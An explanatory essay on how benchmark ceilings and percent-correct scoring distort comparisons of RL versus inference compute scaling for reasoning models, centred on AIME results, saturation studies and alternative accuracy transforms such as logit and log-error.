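# How Benchmark Ceilings and Accuracy Scores Distort Comparisons of Reasoning-Model Scaling

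## The claim that RL compute buys less than inference compute

Reasoning models are language models that write out a long line of working before they answer. A developer can try to improve such a model's performance on, say, competition mathematics by using more computation to train it or by letting it work longer on each answer. Researchers compare the two methods by plotting test scores against computation. In the best-known comparison, a given increase in computation raised scores much less when it was used for training. But no test score can exceed 100 percent, and gains tend to shrink as a model nears that limit, so it is harder than it looks to tell which method is more effective.

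### Two places to spend compute

Companies train a reasoning model in stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of one) in a huge body of text. In a later stage, called reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts problems whose answers a computer can check, and the training makes the kinds of attempts that succeed more likely. RL compute is the computation used in this later stage. The reasoning the model writes before its answer is its chain of thought. According to OpenAI's announcement of o1, *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), the model learned through RL to correct its mistakes, break hard steps into simpler ones and try another approach when the current one fails.

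Inference compute is the computation a trained model uses to answer a question. It depends mostly on how many tokens the model writes while reasoning, though repeated attempts also increase it. OpenAI reported that o1 got 74 percent of the questions right on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics exam for American high school students, with one attempt at each. Taking the consensus of 64 attempts raised this to 83 percent, and using a learned scoring function to rank 1,000 attempts raised it to 93 percent.

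A company pays for RL compute once, but for inference compute every time somebody uses the model. Toby Ord, a researcher at the University of Oxford, made the comparison in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), where he estimated that RL added roughly 1 percent to the cost of training the first reasoning models. If most of the headline results then need 30 times as much inference compute, every answer at that level costs 30 times as much.

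### Slopes on a logarithmic axis

Charts of these effects nearly always plot compute on a logarithmic horizontal axis, where equal distances multiply compute by the same factor. An order of magnitude is a tenfold increase, so a 100-fold increase is two orders of magnitude and a 10,000-fold increase is four. The slope of a line on such a chart is the gain in score per order of magnitude of compute.

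A straight line on this kind of axis means that compute has to grow exponentially for the score to keep rising at a steady pace, as Ord had explained earlier that year in Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025). Small differences in slope also turn into very large differences in compute. Halving the slope squares the factor by which compute must grow for the same gain. At 30 points per order of magnitude, a gain of 60 points takes 100 times the compute, while at 15 points per order of magnitude it takes 10,000 times.

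### AIME

The scores come from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME). Its organiser, the MAA, invites students who did exceptionally well in an earlier round and uses the results to help choose entrants for the national olympiad. Each paper has 15 questions and lasts three hours, and every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. There are two papers a year, AIME I and AIME II, the second for students who cannot sit the first. The score is the number of correct answers, with no partial credit and no penalty for a wrong one, according to an official MAA manual (2008).

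This suits AI testing well because a program can mark the answers and a blind guess has one chance in a thousand of being right. The bottom of the scale is therefore practically zero, compared with 25 percent on a four-way multiple-choice test. Testers often pool a year's two papers, but that still gives only 30 questions, worth 3.3 percentage points each. Inspect Evals' *AIME 2026* (2026), a ready-made version of the test for AI models, lists a score of 76.7 percent for the small model GPT-5-nano, or 23 questions out of 30, with a standard error of nearly 8 points. Laboratories reduce the noise by averaging over many attempts at each question, but the average still depends on the same few questions.

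### Ord's argument

OpenAI's announcement of o1 included two charts of AIME accuracy, one against RL compute and the other against inference compute. Both compute axes were logarithmic, and OpenAI had removed their numbers. In both charts, the points lie close to a straight line. Ord judged that each compute axis covered almost exactly two orders of magnitude and read the accuracies off the ends of the lines. Accuracy rose from about 20 to about 80 percent with 100 times more inference compute, and from about 33 to about 66 percent with 100 times more RL compute.

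The RL line is thus about half as steep. Ord reasoned that climbing from 20 to 80 percent would therefore take twice as many orders of magnitude with RL, so 10,000 times more RL compute would give the same improvement as 100 times more inference compute. By the same rule, 10 times more RL compute would match about 3 times more inference compute.

Two charts for one model are weak evidence for a general rule, so Ord looked for more. The slope for inference compute seems fairly common. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 improved at almost the same rate on another AIME benchmark, and several OpenAI models improved at roughly that rate on the puzzle test ARC-AGI-1. Ord acknowledged that for some combinations of model, method and test, accuracy levels off below 80 percent or has a different slope, often a worse one.

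There is less evidence on RL scaling because companies keep their training curves private. The main additional evidence is a chart from OpenAI's launch video for o3, the successor to o1, which shows accuracy on another version of AIME. The chart covers three orders of magnitude of training compute for o1 and one more for o3, and accuracy rises from about 26 to about 88 percent over that range. The presenters did not explain the horizontal axis. The research group Epoch AI concluded that it most likely measures RL compute alone, because the earliest version of o1 on the chart scores around 25 percent with a ten-thousandth of o3's compute, which would be implausible if the axis included pre-training.

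| Chart | Compute scaled up | Increase | AIME accuracy | Slope (points per order of magnitude) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1, right-hand | Inference | 100 times | about 20% to 80% | 30 |
| o1, left-hand | RL | 100 times | about 33% to 66% | 16.5 |
| o1 and o3, launch video | RL | 10,000 times | about 26% to 88% | 15.5 |

The slope ratio (the inference slope divided by the RL slope) is therefore 1.8 on the o1 charts and 1.9 with the o3 chart, which Ord rounds to 2. Without that rounding, the o1 readings imply that gaining 60 points takes about 4,300 times more RL compute, and the o3 readings imply about 7,400 times more. So "10,000 times" is best read as a round number for something in the thousands.

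Ord also compared how many tokens successive OpenAI models need to reach the same score. He got a consistent result, with each supposed tenfold increase in RL compute cutting the number needed to about a third. For other companies, Ord argues only indirectly that none can be scaling notably better, because their models are roughly as good as OpenAI's. This argument is weak because companies with different slopes can reach similar scores if they started from different base models or used different amounts of compute.

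### From 10,000 to 1,000,000

The most striking number in the essay is Ord's estimate that RL compute would have to grow 1,000,000 times to give a boost the size of one step between GPT-1 and GPT-4. Each of those steps took about 100 times more pre-training compute than the last. Ord took from two earlier studies the estimate that 100 times more training compute is worth about 1,000 times more inference compute, which is three orders of magnitude. Ord counts two orders of magnitude of RL compute for each one of inference, so the same boost would take six orders of magnitude more RL compute.

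This step is much weaker than the one before it. One of the two studies, *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021), concerns Hex, a board game in which two players race to connect opposite sides of the board. Jones trained AI players of many sizes, varied how far ahead they searched during play, and found that 10 times more training compute could replace about 15 times as much compute at play. Applying that ratio twice makes 100 times more training worth 225 times more inference, well short of 1,000. With Ord's factor of two, the million drops to about 50,000. The Hex players also learned by reinforcement learning, from games against themselves, so the experiment is an odd stand-in for pre-training on text.

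The other study, by Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson of Epoch AI, found that cutting training compute by one order of magnitude requires one to two orders of magnitude more inference compute. Ord's figure of 1,000 is in the middle of that range, and using the low or high end instead would change the final figure to 10,000 or 100 million. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, a newer paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, compares models on GPQA Diamond, a test of advanced science questions. A model with a tenth of the training compute needed 1.6 million tokens to match what the larger one did with 111,300, or about 14 times as many, which is close to the figure for Hex.

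Ord drew a bleak forecast from the millionfold figure. RL had looked cheap because companies started with so little of it that they could multiply it many times with little effect on the total cost of training. By July 2025, a chart from xAI suggested that its model Grok 4 had used as much compute for RL as for pre-training. From that point, multiplying RL compute by 10 multiplies the total training cost by 5.5, and further increases raise the total almost in proportion. A millionfold increase would mean replacing each of the 200,000 processors in xAI's data centre with five data centres of the same size. Ord expected perhaps one more jump from cheap RL, which he changed to "another jump or two" in a later version of the essay, *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*.

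### Objections and a possible mechanism

Readers on LessWrong, where Ord also posted *How well does RL scale?*, raised a problem with comparing slopes at all. A model with more RL may level off at a higher score as inference compute increases, and may then solve problems that the earlier model could not solve with any amount of inference compute. Ord accepted that RL lets a model make good use of longer chains of thought, and believed that most of its benefit comes this way. His point was that a company that has paid for the RL must then also pay for the longer answers.

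The same discussion produced a possible explanation for the factor of two. When DeepSeek trained its R1 model, the length of the answers grew roughly in proportion to the number of training steps. If each step uses more compute than the last in this way, total compute grows with the square of the number of steps, so 100 times more compute allows only 10 times more steps. If accuracy also rises with the logarithm of the number of steps, its slope against compute is half what it would have been with answers of constant length. Ord was unsure of the assumptions, and a commenter added that a developer could weaken the effect by controlling the length of answers. If the explanation is right, the shallow slope results partly from this way of training and may not last.

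Epoch AI's reply of February 2026, *How persistent is the inference cost burden?*, agreed that adding inference compute is often the more efficient choice for tasks a model can already solve that way, but doubted the size of the gap. The slopes are based on a handful of points from charts with no numbers on the compute axis, and such trends are often sensitive to details that outsiders cannot see. Methods have probably improved as well. In one study of RL scaling, at much lower levels of compute, a newer training recipe had more than twice the slope of an older one, which would be enough to close the whole gap if it carried over. Epoch AI advised taking the 10,000 figure "with a grain of salt". The missing numbers are less of a problem now, because Ord had by then found a version of the o1 charts that marks relative compute, which is all that a ratio of slopes requires, and it confirmed the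 hundredfold span. The small number of points is still a limitation.

### The shape of the curve

Neither Epoch AI's objections nor the forum's concern the vertical axis, but Ord's own description of the charts gives a reason to examine it. In the essay, Ord calls the straight lines "presumably the central part of a larger S-curve". Accuracy has to stay between 0 and 100 percent, so the lines can't keep rising indefinitely. Ord had already noted in the piece on logarithmic axes that slopes should be steeper near 50 percent for this reason. In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, from earlier in October 2025, Ord also wrote that an S-shaped trend is probably more accurate than a straight one close to either limit.

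If the curves do bend, their slopes depend on where they are measured, and the three readings cover different ranges. The RL line for o1 runs from 33 to 66 percent, entirely within the steep middle. The inference line runs from 20 to 80 percent. The o3 chart ends at 88 percent, where only 12 points are left to gain. Dividing one slope by another treats a point gained at 50 percent and a point gained at 85 percent as equal progress, and the only reason to treat them as equal is that the exam is scored in percent. Another way of scoring might change the ratio.

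## Why percent-correct flattens near the top of a test

Accuracy gains shrink near 100 percent because few points remain. How quickly they shrink depends on what counts as an equal improvement.

### Equal steps in the odds

A common starting assumption is that each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the odds of a correct answer by the same factor. The odds are 1 to 1 at 50 percent accuracy, 4 to 1 at 80 percent and 9 to 1 at 90 percent. The logit is the natural logarithm of these odds, ln(p/(1-p)), where p is the accuracy as a fraction. Under this assumption, each tenfold increase in compute adds a constant amount b to the logit.

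The slope in percentage points follows from the derivative of the logit, ln(p/(1-p)), with respect to p. That derivative is 1/p + 1/(1-p), which simplifies to 1/(p(1-p)). A small rise in the logit therefore raises p by p(1-p) times as much, and the slope is 100·b·p(1-p) percentage points per order of magnitude. The product p(1-p) peaks at 0.25 when accuracy is 50 percent and shrinks to zero as accuracy approaches 0 or 100 percent.

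The table below uses b = 1.386, the natural logarithm of 4, so ten times more compute quadruples the odds of a correct answer. Ord's reading of the o1 inference chart implies the same value. Accuracy rises from 20 to 80 percent with 100 times more compute, which multiplies the odds by 16, or by 4 for each tenfold increase.

| Accuracy | Slope at that point (points per order of magnitude) | Accuracy after 10 times more compute | Gain in points |
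|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.4 | 3.9% | 2.9 |
| 10% | 12.5 | 30.8% | 20.8 |
| 20% | 22.2 | 50.0% | 30.0 |
| 50% | 34.7 | 80.0% | 30.0 |
| 80% | 22.2 | 94.1% | 14.1 |
| 90% | 12.5 | 97.3% | 7.3 |
| 95% | 6.6 | 98.7% | 3.7 |
| 99% | 1.4 | 99.7% | 0.7 |

On the same curve, ten times more compute takes a model from 50 to 80 percent, but only from 90 to 97.3 percent. If someone mistook these two ranges for results from two different methods, the ratio of their slopes would be 30 to 7.3, or about 4.1. By the reasoning behind Ord's comparison, the second method would then need about 13,000 times more compute to match what the first gains from ten times more. Ord's readings are closer to the middle of the scale, where the distortion is much milder.

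Percent-correct also flattens near zero. The slope at 10 percent equals the slope at 90, and a rise from 2.7 to 10 percent multiplies the odds by the same factor as a rise from 90 to 97.3 percent. On a 30-question exam, 2.7 percent is less than one question. A method can therefore look useless over several orders of magnitude and then seem to start working suddenly, even if the odds grew steadily throughout. A training run that starts from a very weak model can have a shallow slope for the same reason as one that ends with a very strong model.

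The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) already uses an odds-based scale to chart the progress of American and Chinese models. Every 400-point gain on this scale multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. But the scale does not show that compute raises the odds at a constant rate, which is a separate assumption. A model can also level off well below 100 percent for reasons unrelated to the test.

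### Easy and hard questions

The calculation above treats all questions on a test as equally hard. AIME questions get harder from the first to the fifteenth, so a model may be nearly certain to solve the early ones but have little chance of solving the last. Each question has its own S-shaped curve, centred on the level of ability at which a model has an even chance of solving it. Accuracy on the whole test is the average of these curves. Because they rise at different points, the average rises more gradually than any one of them.

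The size of this effect depends on how widely the difficulties vary. Suppose they follow a bell curve with standard deviation s, in logits. The curve for one question is close to the cumulative total of a bell curve with a standard deviation of about 1.6 logits, or √(8/π). Averaging over the questions adds the variances of the two bell curves, so the combined curve is wider than the curve for one question by a factor of roughly √(1 + πs²/8), and its slope is smaller by the same factor.

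With s = 1 the factor is only 1.2, but with s = 3 it is 2.1, so the slope is about half what it would be on a uniform test. At 50 percent accuracy, the slope is 16 points per order of magnitude of compute instead of 35. Going from 20 to 80 percent would take more than four orders of magnitude, compared with two on a uniform test. The difference comes only from the choice of questions, since the models and the compute are the same in both cases.

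Slopes from different tests are therefore hard to compare, even over the same range of scores. The problem is smaller on a single test, because the factor is the same for RL and inference compute and cancels when you divide one slope by the other. It cancels only if each kind of compute raises the logit by the same amount on easy and hard questions. That might not be true, since longer reasoning could help most on problems that need many steps.

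The factor also affects how to read b. A value estimated from whole-test scores, such as the 1.386 from Ord's reading, already includes the flattening. If AIME had a spread of 3 logits, a b of 1.386 would require the logit on a typical question to rise by about 3 per order of magnitude, which multiplies the odds of a correct answer by about 19.

Some tests do not have a smooth spread of difficulty. If half the questions are three logits too easy for a model and half are three logits too hard, the model scores 50 percent, but almost no question is close enough to its level for a small improvement to matter. The slope there is only about 6 points per order of magnitude. After the model improves by three logits, it scores 75 percent and the slope rises to about 17, the opposite of what the formula predicts. The p(1-p) rule is a good guide for uniform or smoothly graded tests, but it can fail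 badly on tests with two widely separated difficulty levels.

### Where GPT-5 lost its points

Epoch AI broke down leading models' scores by problem difficulty, using a common scale for questions from the 2025 AIME, the USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO) and the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). The ratings came from Art of Problem Solving, a company that prepares students for competitions, and from Evan Chen, a coach of the US team. The first three questions of an AIME paper are rated level 2, the last two are rated level 6, and olympiad problems are rated levels 7 to 9.

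Several models scored above 95 percent at each of levels 2 to 5, which together cover the first 13 questions of each AIME paper. At level 6, GPT-5 scored highest, at 69 percent. Only four AIME problems are at that level, the last two questions on each of the year's two papers.

Most of the scores come from MathArena, a project that tests models on newly released competitions and gives them four attempts at each question. *MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-5 got 95.0 percent on the whole 2025 AIME, or 114 correct answers in 120 attempts. GPT-5's 69 percent at level 6, the four hardest questions, corresponds to 11 correct answers in 16. It therefore failed five times on those questions and only once in 104 attempts at the other 26. Its odds of success were about 2 to 1 on the hardest questions and about 100 to 1 on the rest, a gap of nearly 4 logits, although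 the 100 to 1 estimate depends on a single failure.

At 95 percent, then, most of the remaining room for improvement on AIME was in four questions. If another tenfold increase in compute quadrupled GPT-5's odds of answering each question correctly, its score would rise from 95.0 to 98.4 percent, and those four questions would account for more than four-fifths of the gain.

Epoch AI attributes the 31 percent that GPT-5 missed at level 6 to unreliability, because the model solved each of the four problems at least once in four attempts. It checked this on 15 problems of similar difficulty from the harder half of HMMT, a student-run competition. GPT-5 scored 78 percent on those and solved all but one at least once. Other models, including the smaller GPT-5-mini, solved the remaining one.

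The distinction matters for comparisons of compute. A developer can overcome unreliability by running many attempts and choosing the most common answer, because an answer that a model reaches 69 percent of the time will nearly always win. More attempts don't help with a problem that the model never solves. Epoch AI's reading is plausible, but four attempts are a lenient test of it, because a model with only a one-in-four chance of solving a problem would still solve it at least once in four attempts about two-thirds of the time.

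Scores fell quickly on problems harder than AIME's. Models had solved each of the five level 7 problems that MathArena graded, though not on every attempt. At level 8, the successes came from an internal xAI run and from experimental models that reached gold-medal standard at the IMO. No model had solved either of the two level 9 problems. Epoch AI also gave the public version of Google's Deep Think ten attempts at each of two 2024 IMO problems, one at level 8 and one at level 9, and it failed every time.

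This describes the models of 2025, and scores have since risen. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a later paper from the MathArena project, reports that GPT-5.5 scored 98 percent on the 2026 USAMO. Scores on a test can move from the steep part of the curve to the flat part between one generation of models and the next.

### AIME today

The top models' AIME scores are now well into the range where percent-correct flattens. Artificial Analysis' *AIME 2025 Benchmark* ranks GPT-5.2 first with 99.0 percent and GPT-5 Codex second with 98.7 percent. The top 1 percent of human participants scored 84.4 percent on the same exam.

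The 2026 exam had new questions, but scores were similar. *GLM 5.2 FP8*, the model card for GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai, lists 99.2 percent for that model, 98.3 for GPT-5.5, 98.2 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 95.7 for Claude Opus 4.8. At this level, the exam can hardly show whether more training still helps. In November, Reflection wrote in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) that its new model, Beam, kept improving as the company increased RL compute, with no sign of a plateau across its whole set of tests. On AIME, with b = 1.386, ten times more compute would raise a score of 98 percent by only 1.5 points, or less than half of one question out of 30.

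Evaluators have begun to retire the AIME. Vals AI stopped running it because scores had saturated, and *AIME* (2026), the company's ranking of 96 models on the 60 questions from 2024 and 2025, is now an archive. In the final version, from April, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview leads with 98.13 percent, and twelve models score above 95 percent. MathArena has added the 2026 exam, but it still maintains only one competition from its original collection, Project Euler, a growing series of mathematical programming problems.

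The Vals AI ranking also shows how the percentage scale makes recent progress look smaller. OpenAI's o1 scored 71.5 percent, GPT-5 scored 93.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 98.1. The first gain was 22 points and the second less than 5, about a fifth as many. The odds of a correct answer were 2.5 to 1 for o1, 14 to 1 for GPT-5 and 52 to 1 for Gemini, so they grew by a factor of 5.6 and then 3.7. In logits, the second gain was three-quarters as large as the first.

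Part of that progress may not be real, because newer models are more likely to have been trained on the questions. Balunovic and colleagues found strong signs of this for the 2024 exam, which makes up half of the Vals AI test. Leaked questions push scores towards the ceiling, where each percentage point corresponds to the most logits, so they exaggerate differences in logits.

Scores this close together are barely related to the models' general capability. *Reasoning is topologically simple* (2026) lists 19 open models' results on 30 AIME problems and their ratings on Epoch AI's capability index, which combines many tests. Fourteen of them solved 28 or 29 problems. Kimi K3 has the highest rating, 157.4, and solved 28, while Qwen3.7-Plus has the lowest, 147.4, and solved 29. The scores that stand out most clearly run opposite to the ratings. For example, GLM-5.3 has the second-highest rating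 but solved only 23 problems, which may reflect the test conditions more than the model's ability.

Anyone who repeated Ord's comparison with current models would therefore need a harder exam. OpenAI's *Advancing science and math with GPT‑5.2* (2025) reports that a version of GPT-5.2 that could run Python code scored 40.3 percent on FrontierMath, a set of expert-level problems. By the p(1-p) rule, a small rise in the logit adds 24 times as many percentage points at 40.3 percent as at 99.0 percent. The true difference depends on how the questions vary in difficulty, but it would still be large.

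### How common saturation is

AIME is one of many tests in this position. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (February 2026), Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues systematically studied 60 text-based tests for language models, including AIME 2025. They drew most candidates from 61 reports by major developers and added widely cited tests from research papers. To be included, each test needed clear scoring rules and a reasonably current ranking of models.

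The study's saturation index is exp(-R²), where R is the gap between the best and fifth-best scores divided by the standard error of that gap. The index is close to 1 when chance could easily explain the differences among the top five models, and close to 0 when the gap is several times its standard error. Values of 0.7 or more count as high saturation, and values of 0.9 or more as very high.

On the mathematics test MATH-500, for example, the top five scores range from 98.2 to 99.2 percent. The study puts the standard error of that 1-point gap at 3.4 points, which makes R 0.30 and the index 0.92. The top five models in Vals AI's final AIME ranking scored between 96.67 and 98.13 percent, and applying the same formula to their scores gives an index of 0.97.

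The standard errors are larger than usual because Akhtar and colleagues replaced the number of questions with its square root, so that a few enormous tests would not dominate the results. MATH-500 therefore counts as if it had about 22 questions. With all 500, its index would drop from 0.92 to 0.14, in the "low" category, while the AIME figure would drop only to 0.78 and remain high. When the researchers tested the effect of this choice, the ranking of the 60 tests barely changed, but only 18 percent stayed in the same category, so the ranking is more trustworthy than the categories.

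With these settings, 29 of the 60 tests had high or very high saturation, and 14 of those were very high. The share was 43 percent among tests less than two years old and 55 percent among those more than five years old, a difference too small to be statistically significant. In a model that included all the factors, age and the number of questions were most consistently associated with saturation.

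The result for size follows partly from the formula, because a longer test has a smaller standard error, so the same gap in scores produces a lower index. But AIME's 30 questions do leave little room to separate models at any level, least of all near the ceiling. The study found no benefit from keeping test questions private, but only four of the 60 tests had private questions. It also found no meaningful difference between open-ended and multiple-choice answers, and AIME's whole-number answers did not prevent saturation.

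The index can be high even when scores are well below 100 percent, because its formula uses the best score so far as a stand-in for the ceiling. LiveBench, a test with regularly updated questions, has an index of 0.99 although its best models score only about 79 percent. Akhtar and colleagues call this clustering of the leading models below the maximum stagnation, and expect that better models could separate again. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (Majumdar, 2026) used the same index to compare types of task. Every mathematics test with high saturation had a nearly perfect top score, while on most writing tests the best scores were well below the maximum. A high index therefore seems to reflect the ceiling of the test in mathematics.

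Models can still differ after their scores have converged. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) looks for those differences in the models' written solutions. The researchers took questions that the three best earlier models had all answered correctly and kept only newer models' correct solutions to them, so accuracy was 100 percent for every model. They then tried to predict how well each model would do on harder questions in the same subject.

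The most successful method used another language model as a judge to compare solutions in pairs. With scores alone, the only available prediction for each model was the average ability of its predecessors. Across 16 models and four subjects, the judge's prediction error was less than a fifth as large, so the solutions contained information about ability that was missing from the scores. The method was less dependable in mathematics, where the tests included three years of AIME. In three of the five half-year periods examined, the judge's predictions were no better than using the average.

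## Logit, error-rate and other transforms of accuracy

The usual remedy for this flattening is to convert accuracy to another scale before measuring slopes. Infinitely many conversions, called monotone transforms, keep the scores in the same order. But the distance between two scores depends on which transform is used, and so does any slope calculated from that distance.

The right transform for comparing compute makes the plot of transformed scores against the logarithm of compute a straight line. The slope is then the same over any range of scores, and the ratio of two slopes has a definite meaning. But whether a transform produces a straight line depends on how scores grow with compute, so choosing a transform means assuming a law of growth.

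### Four transforms and their laws

The logit gives a straight line if each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the odds by the same factor, as in the previous section.

The probit of an accuracy p, written Φ⁻¹(p), is the point on a bell curve, in standard deviations from the mean, below which a share p of the curve's area lies. It rises in a straight line with the logarithm of compute if a model starts to solve each question at some threshold of compute and the logarithms of those thresholds follow a bell curve.

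Each halving of the error rate adds 0.69 to the log-error scale, -ln(1-p), where p is accuracy. Plotted against log compute, this scale gives a straight line if the error rate is a power law, 1-p = k·C^(-a), where C is compute and k and a are constants. Each tenfold increase in compute then removes the same fraction of the remaining errors.

Differences in log accuracy, ln p, correspond to ratios of success rates. Log accuracy gives a straight line against log compute only if accuracy is a power law in compute, which can't hold indefinitely because accuracy would eventually pass 100 percent. Researchers therefore assume that -ln p, which is zero for a perfect score, shrinks as a power law in compute C, so that -ln p = A·C^(-α). Taking a second logarithm, -ln(-ln p), turns this relationship into a straight line against ln C.

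| Transform | Formula | 20% | 50% | 80% | 90% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | ln(p/(1-p)) | -1.39 | 0 | 1.39 | 2.20 | 4.60 |
| Probit | Φ⁻¹(p) | -0.84 | 0 | 0.84 | 1.28 | 2.33 |
| Log-error | -ln(1-p) | 0.22 | 0.69 | 1.61 | 2.30 | 4.61 |
| Log accuracy | ln p | -1.61 | -0.69 | -0.22 | -0.11 | -0.01 |
| Log accuracy with a second logarithm | -ln(-ln p) | -0.48 | 0.37 | 1.50 | 2.25 | 4.60 |

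The logit is the sum of the log-error and log-accuracy values. Near 100 percent, log accuracy is almost zero, so the logit and log-error scales nearly coincide. The version with a second logarithm also nearly matches them there, and only the probit climbs more slowly. The scales differ more at low and middling scores, where the lines on the o1 charts start. A rise from 20 to 50 percent adds 1.39 on the logit scale but only 0.47 on the log-error scale.

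Forecasts depend heavily on the choice of scale. Suppose a method scores 20 percent at some level of compute and 50 percent with ten times as much. Each row of the next table shows the forecast from extending a straight line through those two points on a different scale.

| Scale assumed to be straight | Score with 100 times the initial compute | Score with 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|
| Percent correct | 80% | 110% |
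| Logit | 80% | 94% |
| Probit | 80% | 95% |
| Log-error | 69% | 80% |
| Log accuracy | 125% | 313% |
| Log accuracy with a second logarithm | 74% | 88% |

Forecasts on two of the scales give impossible scores. Forecasts on the other four differ by as much as 15 points, although they start from the same data. Comparisons between methods also depend on the scale. If one method goes from 20 to 50 percent with ten times more compute, and another goes from 50 to 80 percent with the same increase, their slopes are equal in logits and in probits. On the log-error scale, the method that reached 80 percent has almost twice the slope. Mathematics alone can't settle which comparison is right, because that depends on how error rates actually fall as compute grows.

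### Error rate as a power law in RL compute

*Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026), by Tan, Geng and colleagues, tested the log-error law on RL training. The team used the open Qwen2.5 models, which share one architecture and come in seven sizes from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. They trained 63 models on more than 50,000 mathematics problems, ordered from easy to hard, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. They used both base and instruction-tuned models and ran each configuration three times. They then measured the error rate on 500 held-out problems from the same collection.

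Their law is ln L = -k(N)·ln C + E(N), where L is the error rate, N is the number of parameters and C is RL compute. E(N) sets the starting level for each model size, and k(N) is the rate at which ln L falls as ln C rises. This rate increases with model size as k(N) = Kmax/(1 + N0/N), reaching half of Kmax when N equals N0 and approaching Kmax as N grows further.

For the base models, the fit gave a Kmax of 0.135 and an N0 of 13.1 billion parameters. These values imply a slope of 0.114 for the 72B model. At that slope, increasing RL compute tenfold removes 23 percent of the errors, and halving the errors takes about 430 times as much compute.

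The formula explained more than 99 percent of the variation in the data. When fitted to models up to 32B, it gave nearly the right slope for the 72B model, and when fitted to the early part of a training run, it predicted the rest. It also worked for four Llama 3 models, from 1B to 70B, though with a lower Kmax (0.089) than the equivalent Qwen models (0.128).

This is good evidence that RL gains are regular, but weaker evidence that the log-error scale is the right one. Even the best models got about 43 percent of the test problems wrong, so the data stop well short of the range where percent-correct flattens. If accuracy in a training run rises from 35 to 57 percent with 100 times the compute, a straight line on the log-error scale puts accuracy at 47.1 percent at 10 times the starting compute, while straight lines in percent and in logits put it at 46.0 and 45.8. Those differences are smaller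 than the standard deviation of 1.4 points between repeated runs of the 72B base model. The forecasts separate clearly only after another 100-fold increase in compute, when they reach 72 percent on the log-error scale, 79 in percent and 77 in logits.

The high share of explained variation is also less impressive than it looks. It covers all model sizes together, and their final error rates range from 94 percent for the smallest to 44 percent for the largest base model. The formula gives each size its own starting level, so much of the fit probably comes from those levels rather than the shape of the curves.

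An earlier version of the study, *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Tan, Geng and colleagues, 2025), lists slopes fitted separately for models up to 14B, and these do not rise consistently with model size. The 1.5B base model has a slope of 0.034, twice that of the 3B model, although the larger model should have the steeper slope. The later formula gives 0.014 for a 1.5B model.

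In an appendix to the newer version, Tan and colleagues also fit the data with an S-shaped curve that ends at a minimum error rate above zero. This curve fits well too, and when fitted to only the first 30 percent of the steps, it predicts the later parts of runs well. If the S-curve is right, the straight line approximates its steepest part, and extending the line far beyond the data would overestimate the gains from RL.

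### Log accuracy and pre-training compute

The evidence for the log-accuracy law comes from pre-training. In 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report used a similar law to forecast the model's results on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, from models trained with a thousandth of the compute. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues at Apple (2025) tested the law much more widely in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*. They trained 130 models with up to 17 billion parameters and scored them on twelve tests. For models trained on 20 tokens per parameter, they fitted each test with -ln p = A·C^(-α), which has only two constants.

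They chose this form partly because accuracy on several tests curved upwards at low compute and flattened at high compute, which a simple power law in accuracy can't reproduce. They then fitted the law to the smaller training runs and used it to predict the results of runs with up to 6.7 times more compute.

The main alternative was a "broken" power law, which joins two power laws smoothly and has six constants. It fit the smaller runs more closely but predicted the larger ones slightly less well, with an average error of 2.5 percentage points against 2.0 for the simple law, as would be expected if some of its extra constants were fitting noise. Each form did better on six of the twelve tests, so the simple law's advantage is not consistent. Both did badly on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems and the closest of the twelve tests to AIME. The simple law missed by 5.6 points and the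 broken one by 8.1.

Krajewski and colleagues also compared their law with a two-stage method, which predicts a model's loss (how badly it predicts the correct text) from compute, and then its accuracy from the loss. The two-stage method's errors were about three times as large, whether the second stage used a straight line or a logistic curve. But the logistic curve related accuracy to loss, and the researchers did not fit the logit directly against the logarithm of compute. The results therefore favour predicting accuracy directly from compute, but do not show whether log accuracy is a better scale than the logit.

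The study also examined inference compute in the form of repeated attempts. On HumanEval, the researchers measured the share of problems that a model solved at least once in k attempts. The double logarithm of this share was roughly linear in the logarithm of k, so the transform that gave a linear trend for training compute also did so for the number of attempts. But the slope was steeper for models with more training compute, so the combined formula needs a term that multiplies the logarithm of training compute by the logarithm of k. If this holds generally, the rate at which inference compute can substitute for training compute depends on the amount of each. This evidence is about pre-training and programming problems, and counting a problem as solved after one success in k attempts assumes that something can reliably pick out the correct answer.

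### A Gompertz curve from errors on single tokens

The fits above are empirical, but *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) offers a reason to expect the log-accuracy law. It starts from the well-established finding that loss falls as a power law in training compute, L = A·C^(-α), where L is the part of the loss that training can remove. L is roughly the negative logarithm of the probability that the model produces the correct next token, which makes that probability about e^(-L).

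Suppose an answer takes T tokens and every one of them has to be right. If the errors are independent, the probability of a correct answer is the product of the T separate probabilities:

accuracy = (e^(-L))^T = e^(-LT) = exp(-A·T·C^(-α))

Taking the logarithm gives -ln p = A·T·C^(-α), the law Krajewski and colleagues fitted, with T absorbed into the constant. The plot of p against the logarithm of compute is a Gompertz curve, an S-curve that rises quickly from zero and approaches its upper limit more gradually.

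If, for example, an answer takes 1,000 tokens and the model gets one token in a thousand wrong, it answers 37 percent of questions correctly. Halving the error rate per token raises accuracy to 61 percent, and two more halvings raise it to 78 and then 88 percent.

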